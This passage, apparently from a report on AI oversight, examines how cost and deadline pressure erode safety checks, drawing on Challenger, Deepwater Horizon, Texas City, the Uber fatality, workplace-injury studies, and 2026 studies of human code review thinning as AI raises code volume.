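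*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this kind of choice for SNAP, the American food-assistance program. It compares ordinary staff review with a combined approach in which staff also follow up errors flagged by AI. Among jurisdictions where both approaches reached the target for payment errors, ordinary review cost a median of 4.2 times as much when each flag took ten minutes to check, and 8.0 times as much when it took two and a half. If ordinary reviewers succeeded in 90 percent of their checks, the ratio fell to 2.5. Agencies might not achieve these simulated results in practice, but an agency that refused to change its review for fear of weakening it could be paying several times more than it needs to.

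Human review can also introduce errors. Lonkar recommends that companies record how often reviewers correct a machine's mistake, accept one, change something that was already right, or pass on a case they can't resolve. Without such records, neither supporters nor critics of a check know how well it works.

*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that an AI tool pays for itself even with full review if checking its output takes much less work than producing it, as when the tool copies figures from a form. The tool doesn't pay for itself with full review if checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision, as with many questions of judgment. A company can then drop the tool or the check, and sometimes it should drop the tool. Executives who have staked their jobs on the tool's success will be tempted to drop the check instead, but the calculation doesn't justify using the tool without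 it.

### Which checks should go first

If managers do calculate in the ways described above, pressure for quick returns should remove or thin some checks sooner than others. A check should be most at risk when:

- Its cost is visible. A specialist team with its own budget should go before an equally expensive check that engineers carry out as part of their other work.
- It is on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when a project finishes. Tests that hold up a release should lose time before monitoring that runs alongside the product.
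- Its benefit is rare or late. A check that catches small mistakes every week should outlast one that prevents a disaster every ten years, even if the second prevents more harm on average.
- Others bear the loss. Checks that protect a company's own money and secrets should outlast those that protect customers or the public.

A company that dropped only wasteful checks would measure how many errors each check caught before dropping it, and would keep sampling afterwards to see whether more errors were getting through. It would also cut some cheap, quick checks that caught nothing and keep some expensive ones that delayed a launch.

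Real cases will rarely distinguish clearly between the predictions. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release is expensive, delays the launch, guards against something rare and mainly protects outsiders, so it is at risk under all four predictions. If a laboratory shortens such a test, the cut fits the theory but doesn't show which feature made the test vulnerable. Comparisons within one company are more informative, especially between checks that cost about the same but differ in who would bear the loss.

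## What other industries show about safety under production pressure

Companies were skipping safety checks to meet deadlines long before AI, and some of the results were bad enough that governments investigated and recorded which checks the companies had skipped. Researchers have also used such cases to explain how an organization can become less safe without anyone deciding that it should.

### Drift toward an accident

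After an accident, investigators can usually find somebody who broke a rule. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argues that this explains very little, because people bend rules every day to get their work done. Civil servants, for example, can slow their office down just by following every instruction to the letter. Rasmussen wanted to know why these everyday adjustments so often move work toward an accident.

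In Rasmussen's model, people can do a job in many ways, but they face three limits. The company fails if they spend too much, they wear out if they work too hard, and they have an accident if they work too carelessly. Managers push work away from the cost limit by asking for efficiency, and staff move it away from the workload limit by finding easier ways to do it. Both pressures tend to bring the work closer to the accident limit, and no equally steady pressure moves it back.

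Staff find the easier ways by trying small changes. Suppose the insurer's clerk, who has too many letters to handle in the time available, finds that skipping the standard paragraphs saves a minute. Nothing goes wrong, so the clerk skips them every time, and a month later tries skipping the policy number too.

The clerk gets no warning because dangerous work usually has several layers of protection, so when one fails, the others hold and nothing visibly goes wrong. Whether it is safe to skip a step depends on whether people in other departments have skipped theirs, which nobody can see from their own desk. Rasmussen concludes that layered defenses are likely to decay wherever cost pressure dominates.

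In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions in several departments and companies. A shipyard had added equipment, trucks came aboard overloaded, the ship carried too many passengers, and managers pressed the crew for time. Each decision-maker was trying to run their own part of the business efficiently, and none of them could see the whole operation. An ordinary lapse by the crew then set off the accident, and if that lapse had been prevented, another would probably have caused an accident later.

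Adding a safety margin does little good in this model because people use it up. Drivers with better brakes, for example, may drive faster. Safety campaigns work only while they last. Rasmussen recommends instead showing people where the limit is and letting them practice working near it. The insurer could do something similar by mixing letters with known errors into the clerk's pile and reporting how many the clerk caught.

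The model is hard to test because it doesn't predict how fast work will drift, and the accident limit may be impossible to locate until somebody crosses it. Rasmussen cites court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl as evidence that cost pressure in a competitive environment moved organizations toward accidents. Chernobyl fits this claim poorly, since a Soviet state power station had no competitors. All four cases also ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organizations drift and then correct themselves.

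### The capability trap

In Rasmussen's model, cutting corners makes work more dangerous but keeps costs down. Repenning and Sterman (2001) argue in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* that cutting corners eventually raises costs too. They base this on more than a dozen case studies of companies' improvement efforts, in industries from semiconductors to oil.

In their account, output is the hours people work multiplied by what they produce per hour. Output per hour depends on capability, which includes reliable machines, trained staff and good procedures. Capability declines unless people spend time maintaining it. A manager who needs more output can ask people to work longer, but only up to a point. After that, workers find the time by skipping maintenance, training and documentation.

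Cutting upkeep raises output at first. Suppose a team works 40 hours a week, with 32 hours on production and eight on upkeep, and makes 10 units an hour. Its weekly output is 320 units. If the team cuts upkeep to two hours and spends the other six on production, output rises to 380. If the neglect then lowers hourly output by 3 percent a month, weekly output is still about 326 units after five months, but falls to about 317 after six and 264 after a year. A manager who evaluated the change over only the first five months would see output above the original 320 throughout.

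If the team restores its eight hours of upkeep after a year, output drops at once from 264 units to 222 and recovers only as the upkeep takes effect. A manager who is already missing targets will find it hard to propose that change. More often, managers respond to the shortfall by demanding more work, which leads to more shortcuts.

Managers also draw the wrong lesson when pressure seems to work. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager needs six more hours of productive work per person each week and puts pressure on the staff. The staff find two hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and four by quietly dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of pressure by a factor of three. The staff have reason to hide what they dropped. Engineers at one company called their weekly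 progress meeting the "liars' club" because each of them hid defects, hoping someone else's would be found first.

The best evidence that companies can recover from cutting preventive maintenance comes from the chemical company Du Pont. In 1991 it was spending 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, but its plants were running 10 to 15 percent less of the time. Earlier cost cuts had reduced planned maintenance, so more machines broke down, and mechanics were too busy with repairs to prevent further breakdowns. A team at the company built a role-playing game that let employees experience years of this cycle in a few hours. At plants that had adopted the team's program by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7 percent. Du Pont did not assign plants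 to the program at random, so better-run plants may have been quicker to join.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, had fallen into the same trap after cost cutting in the 1980s. It adopted the program in 1994, and its maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months. A company that judged the program at that point might have canceled it. By 1998 the average time between pump failures had risen from 12 months to 58, and the refinery had cut safety incidents and lost hours to a quarter of their earlier levels. These results come largely from the refinery's own staff. The staff had also learned in 1996 that BP meant to close the site, which gave them another reason to work differently.

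The trap fits some safeguards better than others. Training reviewers and documenting a model build capability, so a company that skips them will later work more slowly and less well. The clerk's check on outgoing letters builds capability only if the insurer uses the errors the clerk finds to improve the model. If the insurer only corrects each letter, dropping the check lets more errors through but doesn't make later letters harder to write.

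### Normalization of deviance

A check can also fail while everyone carries it out as written. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this when studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Thiokol managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

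Vaughan had been looking for a case of organizational misconduct and thought the Challenger disaster was one, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. But records in the National Archives suggested that NASA had a clear procedure for deciding whether to launch and had followed it consistently for years.

After a shuttle flight, engineers would find that hot gas had eroded an O-ring. They would study the problem, apply a fix and conclude that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle then flew again and came back safely. At the next review, engineers compared any new damage with what they had accepted at the last one, so the standard moved a little each time and nobody compared it with the original. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

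The warnings were easy to discount at the time. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which made the latest fix seem to have worked. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur, while others became so common that engineers took them as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. By the time of the accident, NASA had launched 24 shuttle flights without a disaster. By the rule of thumb for clean records, that was only enough to be 95 percent confident that the chance of losing a shuttle on any one launch was below about one in eight.

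NASA stopped flights for dangers it recognized, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but production pressure determined how it handled doubtful cases. When the shuttle seemed to be tolerating a problem, the schedule and budget didn't allow a full analysis, so NASA kept flying without settling whether the problem was dangerous.

NASA also had a four-level Flight Readiness Review that should have caught the problem, because engineers were supposed to challenge one another's conclusions. But the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for data and analysis. Once those engineers had accepted the erosion, each level of review passed their conclusion up to the next. As a result, the standard applied in the review became weaker, even though its procedure and formal power to stop a launch stayed the same.

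NASA had also made things worse by cutting its safety staff even as it flew more often, and by handing more of their work to contractors. The safety staff depended on the organization they were supposed to watch for their money and authority. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission called for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority. NASA created the office but didn't give it direct authority, and safety staff at its centers still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. When budgets tightened in the 1990s, NASA cut safety staff again. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia and another crew of seven, after years of treating falling foam insulation much as it had treated eroded O-rings.

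Vaughan's account explains the years of flights with damaged seals better than it explains the night before the Challenger launch, when engineers objected and managers overruled them. It also relies on only two disasters. Vaughan, who worked on the Columbia investigation, warns that looking back from an accident draws attention to everything associated with it. Accident investigations don't cover the mistakes that NASA's reforms prevented between 1986 and 2003.

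### The tests that Deepwater Horizon did without

On April 20, 2010, gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people and starting the largest offshore oil spill in American history. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the bottom of the well until another rig came to finish it. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling listed nine decisions that had raised the risk of a blowout while potentially saving time, and found that a less risky alternative had been available for each. The last column below shows whether each decision meant giving up a test or other confirmation that the well was sound.

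| Decision | Did it save time? | Did it give up a test or confirmation? |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more of the preferred devices for centering the pipe | Yes | No |
| Not waiting for a test of the cement's stability, or not redesigning the cement | Yes | Yes |
| Not running instruments down the well to evaluate the cement | Yes | Yes |
| Using leftover materials in the fluid that separates mud from seawater | Yes | No |
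| Removing heavy mud from the pipe above the well before setting a backup cement plug | Unclear | No |
| Setting that plug 3,000 feet below the sea floor, in seawater | Unclear | No |
| Not installing additional physical barriers | Yes | No |
| Not investigating further after troubling results from a pressure test | Yes | Yes |
| Bypassing the tanks that collect returning mud, and doing other jobs at the same time | Yes | Partly, because it made the flow from the well harder to monitor |

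The cement stability test shows how a check can become ineffective without anyone canceling it. Halliburton's cement contained nitrogen bubbles, which had to stay small and separate until the cement set. Two laboratory tests in February indicated that the mixture was unstable. Halliburton sent BP the results of one, without comment, and the Commission found no evidence that BP looked at them. A test in mid-April also failed. Laboratory staff then conditioned the cement for twice as long and tested it again.

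That last test started at about 2 a.m. on April 18 and would normally have taken 48 hours. Halliburton finished pumping the cement at 12:40 a.m. on April 20, before the 48 hours were up. The result arguably suggested a stable mixture, but BP received it six days after the explosion. Even a perfectly run test can't stop a bad decision if it ends after the decision has been made.

BP also had technicians on the rig to evaluate the cement once it was in place. The company sent them home on the morning of April 20 because no fluid had escaped into the surrounding rock during pumping, which it took as a sign of success. The evaluation might not have changed anything, because the instruments work better once cement has fully set and can't examine the cement inside the bottom section of pipe.

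Later that day the crew tested whether the well would hold when they reduced the pressure inside it. The readings were a warning that it might not, but the crew and BP's managers on the rig accepted an explanation that let the work continue.

The National Commission wrote that it could not say whether anyone at BP or its contractors had consciously chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper. It had selected its list of examples because they might have saved time, so the fact that seven clearly did doesn't show how much time pressure mattered. Some of the riskiest choices were made for other reasons. BP pumped only about 350 barrels of mud through the well before cementing, when a full circulation would have taken 2,760, because its engineers feared that longer pumping would fracture the rock.

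The Commission was firmer in finding that BP lacked a procedure for reviewing late changes. BP had seriously reviewed the original well design, but it did not formally review changes to the drilling procedure in the last days and weeks. Its plan for closing up the well changed repeatedly in the final week. A company under pressure makes many of its compromises near the deadline, after the original plan has passed review.

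### Texas City and the wrong safety measure

Five years earlier, on March 23, 2005, operators restarting a processing unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and ignited. The explosion and fire killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

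The board blamed cost cutting by BP and by Amoco, the refinery's previous owner. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*, the board's chair told reporters that BP had ordered its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent between 1998 and 2000, which reduced spending on maintenance and equipment at Texas City. The cuts began the year BP sold its Lima refinery, where its own staff had just shown the benefits of better maintenance.

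BP disputed the connection. In EHS Today's *CSB*, a spokesperson said the company's own investigation had not identified budget decisions as a root cause. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. A budget cut can leave a refinery with worn equipment and fewer ways to recover from a mistake, but the mistake that overfills a tower may come several years later. An across-the-board target also leaves each plant to decide what to give up, so head office may never learn which protections it has lost.

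Fewer of BP's workers were getting hurt in everyday accidents such as falls. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken this for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions, CBS News reported in 2007. Controlling that risk, known as process safety, depends on different work, such as testing alarms and replacing corroded pipes. A refinery can therefore get better at preventing falls while its alarms stop working. This is the multitask problem across a whole company, where preventing personal injuries is the measured task.

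The government had made a similar mistake by concentrating federal workplace inspections on sites with high injury rates, which drew inspectors' attention away from rare catastrophes, according to Convenience Store News' *BP, OSHA Get 'F' in Government's Final Report*. Baker's group, formally the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), warned that periods without a disaster can breed complacency, and that "people can forget to be afraid".

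The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) recommended that regulators require refineries and chemical plants to assess how mergers, reorganizations, downsizing and budget cuts would affect safety. This addresses the problem of cuts that weaken safety without anyone noticing. A manager who had to write down how a smaller maintenance budget would affect the alarms would at least have to find out.

### Uber's second operator

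An early death involving AI followed the removal of a human check. On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2019 report that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

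Uber had limited the car's automatic braking in several ways:

- It disabled the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car whenever Uber's own software was driving.
- When Uber's software detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms.
- If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake as hard as it could to make the impact less severe.

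These limits left the human operator, who was looking at a phone, as the main protection in an emergency. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each test car. The board concluded that removing the second person gave the remaining operator more to do and took away a layer of protection. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

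The board did not find that Uber had removed the second operator to save money or meet a deadline. The evidence for commercial pressure comes from journalists. Daisuke Wakabayashi reported in the New York Times in March 2018 that the self-driving unit was trying to start a driverless service by the end of the year and preparing to impress Uber's new chief executive on a planned visit. His report makes production pressure plausible but doesn't connect it to the removal of the second operator.

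Uber said it had removed the second person because their job was to record what happened around the car, which staff could do afterwards from the car's logs. If so, Uber may have judged the position by its official purpose and missed the protection that a second person watching also gave. Uber put a second operator back when it resumed testing on public roads. This is one of several safeguards that companies have restored after an AI failure.

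### Injuries at firms that didn't make the news

Inquiries start with a disaster, so they can't show how often the same cuts do no harm. No one would have investigated the imaginary insurers that dropped the clerk's check and were lucky. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows that the O-rings failed can pick out the memos about O-rings from everything else that worried NASA's engineers.

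Injury statistics avoid much of this problem because they include firms where nothing dramatic happened. Caskey and Ozel used government records from individual workplaces and found more injuries at firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts. The difference was larger where unions were weaker and where injury claims had less effect on a firm's insurance premiums. Both patterns are consistent with firms cutting safety more readily when other people bear the loss. But firms that narrowly meet forecasts may differ from others in ways the records don't capture, so the comparison doesn't prove that pressure to meet forecasts caused the additional injuries.

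*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines pressure from outside the firm at American metal mines, whose managers have little influence over world metal prices. Injury rates and safety violations rose when prices did. A higher price makes each lost hour of production more costly, so a mine has more to gain by hurrying. This is strong evidence that production pressure can cause injuries, because a dangerous mine can't raise the world price of its metal.

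A shortage of money can also hurt workers. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found higher injury rates at firms with more debt. Rates also rose when a firm's cash flow fell unexpectedly, and dropped when the firm received an unexpected boost in cash. The mining study similarly found that events that gave mines more cash without making production more valuable reduced injuries.

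These results mean that good times and bad times can both weaken safety, for different reasons. A company that has failed to earn a return on AI resembles the indebted firms, because it may not be able to pay for checks. An AI laboratory with customers waiting for its next model resembles a mine when metal prices are high. It may have plenty of money for testing and still lose a lot of revenue for each week that testing delays the release, so more funding would not remove its reason to hurry.

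Safety doesn't always come at the expense of production. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random within high-injury industries, which gave researchers a natural experiment. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. They had no detectable effect on employment, sales, credit ratings or business survival.

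The result is evidence against the idea that firms have already made every safety improvement worth its cost, although it is an average across many kinds of workplace and a small loss of sales could have gone undetected. If they had, an inspector could reduce injuries only by making firms spend more than the injuries cost. Some of the inspected firms had probably overlooked cheap improvements, as the Lima refinery had. One team there had known for eight years how to stop a waste of butane. When it did, the fix took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

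The injury studies are a limited guide to AI because they mostly count everyday injuries, which happen often enough for researchers to compare firms. Texas City showed that a company can reduce those injuries while the risk of a catastrophe grows. The studies are therefore good evidence that financial pressure affects safety, but they can't show how much it affects protection against the rarest and worst events.

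### What carries over to AI

Much of the drift that Rasmussen and Vaughan describe is likely to occur with AI, because drift depends on people getting no warning when they cut corners. A clerk who skims an AI-drafted letter usually gets no warning. The clerk may also assume that the developer tested the model, while the developer assumes that customers check what the model writes. Either could then become less careful without noticing that the other had done the same.

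An AI laboratory can rerun an evaluation under new conditions after a bad result, as Halliburton did, and at much lower cost. The new conditions may be more realistic or just easier to pass, so a passing result means little without a record of the earlier attempts. A developer that changes a model or its instructions after testing is in the position BP was in when it rewrote its plan in the final week. An internal safety team that relies on the product team for money and information has the same weakness that NASA's safety staff had.

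AI also differs from these industries in ways that make the old lessons less reliable:

- Hazards change faster. An O-ring behaved in much the same way from one flight to the next, so NASA's record told it something, though less than it thought. A new model can have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and a clean record with the old one is then weak evidence about the new one.
- Outsiders may bear more of the loss. BP's explosion killed people at its own refinery and cost more than $1.5 billion. A company whose AI gives bad advice to strangers may never hear about the harm.
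- Some safeguards are easier to restore. Refinery pipes that have corroded for ten years take a long time to replace, while a company can switch a filter back on in minutes. A team of experienced reviewers is more like the pipes.
- Records are poorer. American employers have to log serious workplace injuries, and the statistical studies depend on such data. Companies keep no comparable public count of errors in AI-written letters or code, so researchers can't yet compare error rates at firms under more and less financial pressure.

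But experiments are much easier with AI. A refinery can't run the same startup twice, once with a working alarm and once without, to see whether the tower overfills. The insurer can take a thousand drafts with known errors, put them through both the old review and a cheaper one, and count the errors each misses before any customer receives a letter.

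## Human review of AI output when volume rises

Software companies already keep many of the records that such an experiment would need. Their tools log who wrote each change to a program, who reviewed it and whether the reviewer commented. Researchers have used these logs to study what happens to human review when AI lets people produce far more work.

In most software teams, an engineer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which is a proposed code change. A colleague reads it and may ask for revisions. Once the colleague approves, the engineer merges the change into the shared code, and customers eventually receive it. This code review catches mistakes and teaches the reviewer how the code works. As long as nobody can merge a change without review, the reviewer can stop a faulty one from reaching customers.

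### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure progress by merged code changes per engineer per month, and it paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 code changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

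The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. But output could have risen for reasons other than AI, such as pressure to meet the target.

He and colleagues compared each engineer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for the change in output over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Comparing engineers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because the early users were already much more productive. Suppose an engineer goes from 20 changes a month to 28, a rise of 40 percent, while those coworkers go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10 percent. Something other than starting to use AI presumably explains the coworkers' rise, so dividing 1.40 by 1.10 leaves a rise of about 27 percent for AI.

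Economists call this method difference-in-differences. This version is "staggered" because engineers started using AI in different months. As an equation:

log(yᵢₜ) = aᵢ + mₜ + b × Aᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of changes that engineer i submitted in month t, aᵢ covers everything constant about the engineer, mₜ covers whatever affected the whole company that month, and eᵢₜ is random variation. Aᵢₜ is 1 in months when the engineer used AI and 0 otherwise, so b measures the effect of using it. The estimate of b was 0.20, which means that using AI raised the number of changes by about 22 percent on average.

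The method assumes that without AI, adopters' output would have followed the same path as their colleagues'. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption. An engineer who started using AI and resolved to work harder in the same month would still distort the result. The equation also compares later adopters with early ones, although the early adopters' output was still climbing. Two methods that avoid this problem gave smaller effects of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

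The effect grew, so a single average summarizes it poorly. Output rose by about 12 percent when an engineer started using AI and kept rising with use. He and colleagues' main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had raised an engineer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling came from a company-wide rise that the method can't attribute to AI.

The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that engineers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. The added work therefore seems to have been real, though nobody measured its value to customers.

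### What happened to the reviewers

The company's volume of code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level then. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle.

As a result, the share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The remaining human review also became thinner, as the share of changes with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Both before and after, about half of all changes received only an approval without any written comment.

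Percentages hide how much the total grew. This table applies them to a company that starts with 100 changes and ends with 310:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewer commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human reviewer approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed the change | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed the change (with or without a human) | 19 | 260 |

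The number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, even though reviewers together commented on about two-thirds more changes than before. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month.

Silent approval is an imperfect sign of careless review, because a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say, or skim it and add a remark about spacing. Half of the changes got silent approval even before the target, so the company was not examining everything closely then either. Even so, reviewers who suddenly have twice as many changes to approve but comment on no more than before are probably reading less of each.

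The review figures are also weaker evidence of cause than the output figures, because they are trends at one company with no comparison group, and managers made some of the changes deliberately. Late in the period, the company began sending some code through AI review and automatic approval. Managers had a reason to do this because the target counted merged changes regardless of how they were reviewed, which is another example of the multitask problem.

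### The arithmetic of a review queue

Reviewers can keep up with their work only if

A × c × t ≤ N × h

A is the number of changes that arrive each week, c is the share that people review, and t is the time they spend on each. N is the number of reviewers, and h is the hours each has for reviewing.

Suppose a team submits 80 changes a week and reviews them all, at half an hour each. That takes 40 hours, so five reviewers with ten hours each can keep up. If AI raises the number of changes to 120, review takes 60 hours, but the reviewers have only 50, so the backlog grows by 20 changes a week. After ten weeks, 200 changes are waiting, and a new one has to wait two weeks for review.

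Waits for review get longer even before reviewers run out of time. In the simplest textbook model, one reviewer handles changes that arrive at random and vary in length. The average wait is the average review time multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews take half an hour on average, the average wait is two hours when the reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time and nine and a half hours at 95 percent. Increasing the amount of work by less than a fifth therefore makes the wait almost five times as long.

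A company whose reviewers can't keep up can add reviewers, let work slow down, review less or automate. The company that doubled its output did all four. If its reviewers were just keeping up at the start, its figures give a rough estimate of the strain on them. A rose to 3.1 times its old level and N to 1.5 times, while c fell from 89 to 68 percent. To keep up, each reviewer would have had to spend 58 percent more hours on review, 37 percent less time on each change, or some of both. Meanwhile, the typical change became about three-quarters larger.

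At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of changes across the company took at least 66 hours to go from the first saved work to merging. This figure later improved only because more changes bypassed full review, so the improvement did not mean that review had recovered. Among changes on which a person commented, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours at the peak and still took about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise in volume.

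Adding reviewers is hard because engineers who review code usually write it too, so each new hire adds code to check as well as capacity to check it. New hires don't know the code yet either. Automation also has limits. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25 across the whole production chain. This means that if AI becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to human effort, companies increase their use of AI relative to human effort by only about 2.5 percent. AI therefore mostly needs people working alongside it and can't easily replace them.

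Review queues have grown at many companies. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more changes than other teams, but took 91 percent longer to review them and completed only 21 percent more tasks. Writing and testing code is roughly 25 to 35 percent of the work of making software. If AI halves the time spent on 30 percent of the work, the whole job gets only 15 percent shorter, and longer reviews reduce that saving.

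Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 45 percent of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders in a LeadDev survey called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in that answer. But the review queue also appears in work logs, which don't depend on opinion.

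### Firms where review became slower and fuller

The company with the doubling target may not be typical. The August version of *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, an analytics platform for engineering teams, to study 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After a firm adopted AI agents, its engineers wrote 30 percent more lines of code. The number of tasks the firm finished did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent.

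Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with data up to August 2026 from 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that lines of code were now up 44 percent and code changes 36 percent. Finished tasks were up about 14 percent, a result of borderline statistical significance. Both versions of the paper identify code review as the bottleneck, consistent with He and colleagues.

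At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, the time from submitting a change to its approval rose by 56 percent. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, reviews took 59 percent longer, and comments per change rose by 39 percent. Woodruff had written that most teams approve code with little scrutiny when its volume surges, but withdrew the claim after reading their paper.

The size of the increase could explain much of the difference. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms put 43 percent more labor into review, slightly more than the 36 percent rise in changes, partly by having people write less code themselves. To keep pace in the same way, the company with the doubling target would have had to triple its review hours. Its official target also rewarded merging, and many of the 655 firms may have had no such target. If size is the explanation, review can absorb a moderate rise in volume but not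 a large one, though nobody has yet located the limit between 1.4 and 3 times the old volume.

Review could also have collapsed at some of the 655 firms without showing in the average. Woodruff points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than others. The average number of comments can also be misleading. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes drew about 9 percent more human comments than similar changes by the same engineers in the same month, even as the share of all changes with any comment fell.

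The firms that kept reviewing carefully now have a stronger reason to stop. In Chen and Stratton's five-year simulation, software output grows by 58 percent by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341 percent if review speeds up as fast as coding does. An executive looking for a return on AI could read the difference as output lost to careful review. Woodruff worries that a company can shorten its approval times either by helping people understand changes faster or by letting more changes through unread, and that a dashboard would show the same improvement in both cases.

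### Whether the software got worse

Less human review reduces safety only if reviewers would have caught problems that now get through. He and colleagues looked for signs of such problems after changes had been merged. The share of changes that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly. They also checked whether engineers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. Engineers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. Engineers who merged AI-written changes were apparently busier in general, and the difference of about half a point between the two increases could easily be chance.

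These results make a sudden drop in quality unlikely. They are less reassuring about the total number of faults, which affects customers in a way that the share of changes containing faults does not. By April 2026, AI use was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts per developer and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones.

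Reverts would also fail to reveal rare and serious faults. Suppose one AI-written change in 20,000 opens a hole that an attacker could use. The study included about 59,000 changes the company had labeled AI-written, so about three would contain such a hole. Three more reverts would barely change the revert rate, and engineers revert a change only after someone notices a problem. He and colleagues say their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability (how easily engineers can understand and change the code later).

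Other evidence is mixed. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, though their data don't cover outages. In the Faros data, teams that used AI heavily had 9 percent more bugs. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes studies in which developers released more software but worked longer hours and fixed problems after the code had gone live.

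Automated tests stop some of the worse code before it reaches customers. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that CircleCI, a company that runs such tests, analyzed 28 million sets of test runs and found that only 70.8 percent succeeded, the lowest share in five years. The low figure partly reflects tests catching faulty changes, but it also suggests that the incoming code was getting worse while people at some companies were reading less of it.

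The company with the doubling target lost human checking. It may also have become less safe, depending on how much its silent reviewers had been catching and how much its AI tools caught instead. Reverts don't show either amount.

### How people stop checking

Reviewers can stop checking without anyone telling them to. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without evaluating it carefully. Some had done so on purpose, because the task mattered little or they were short of time. Others realized it only afterwards. One user checked the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed reliable: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

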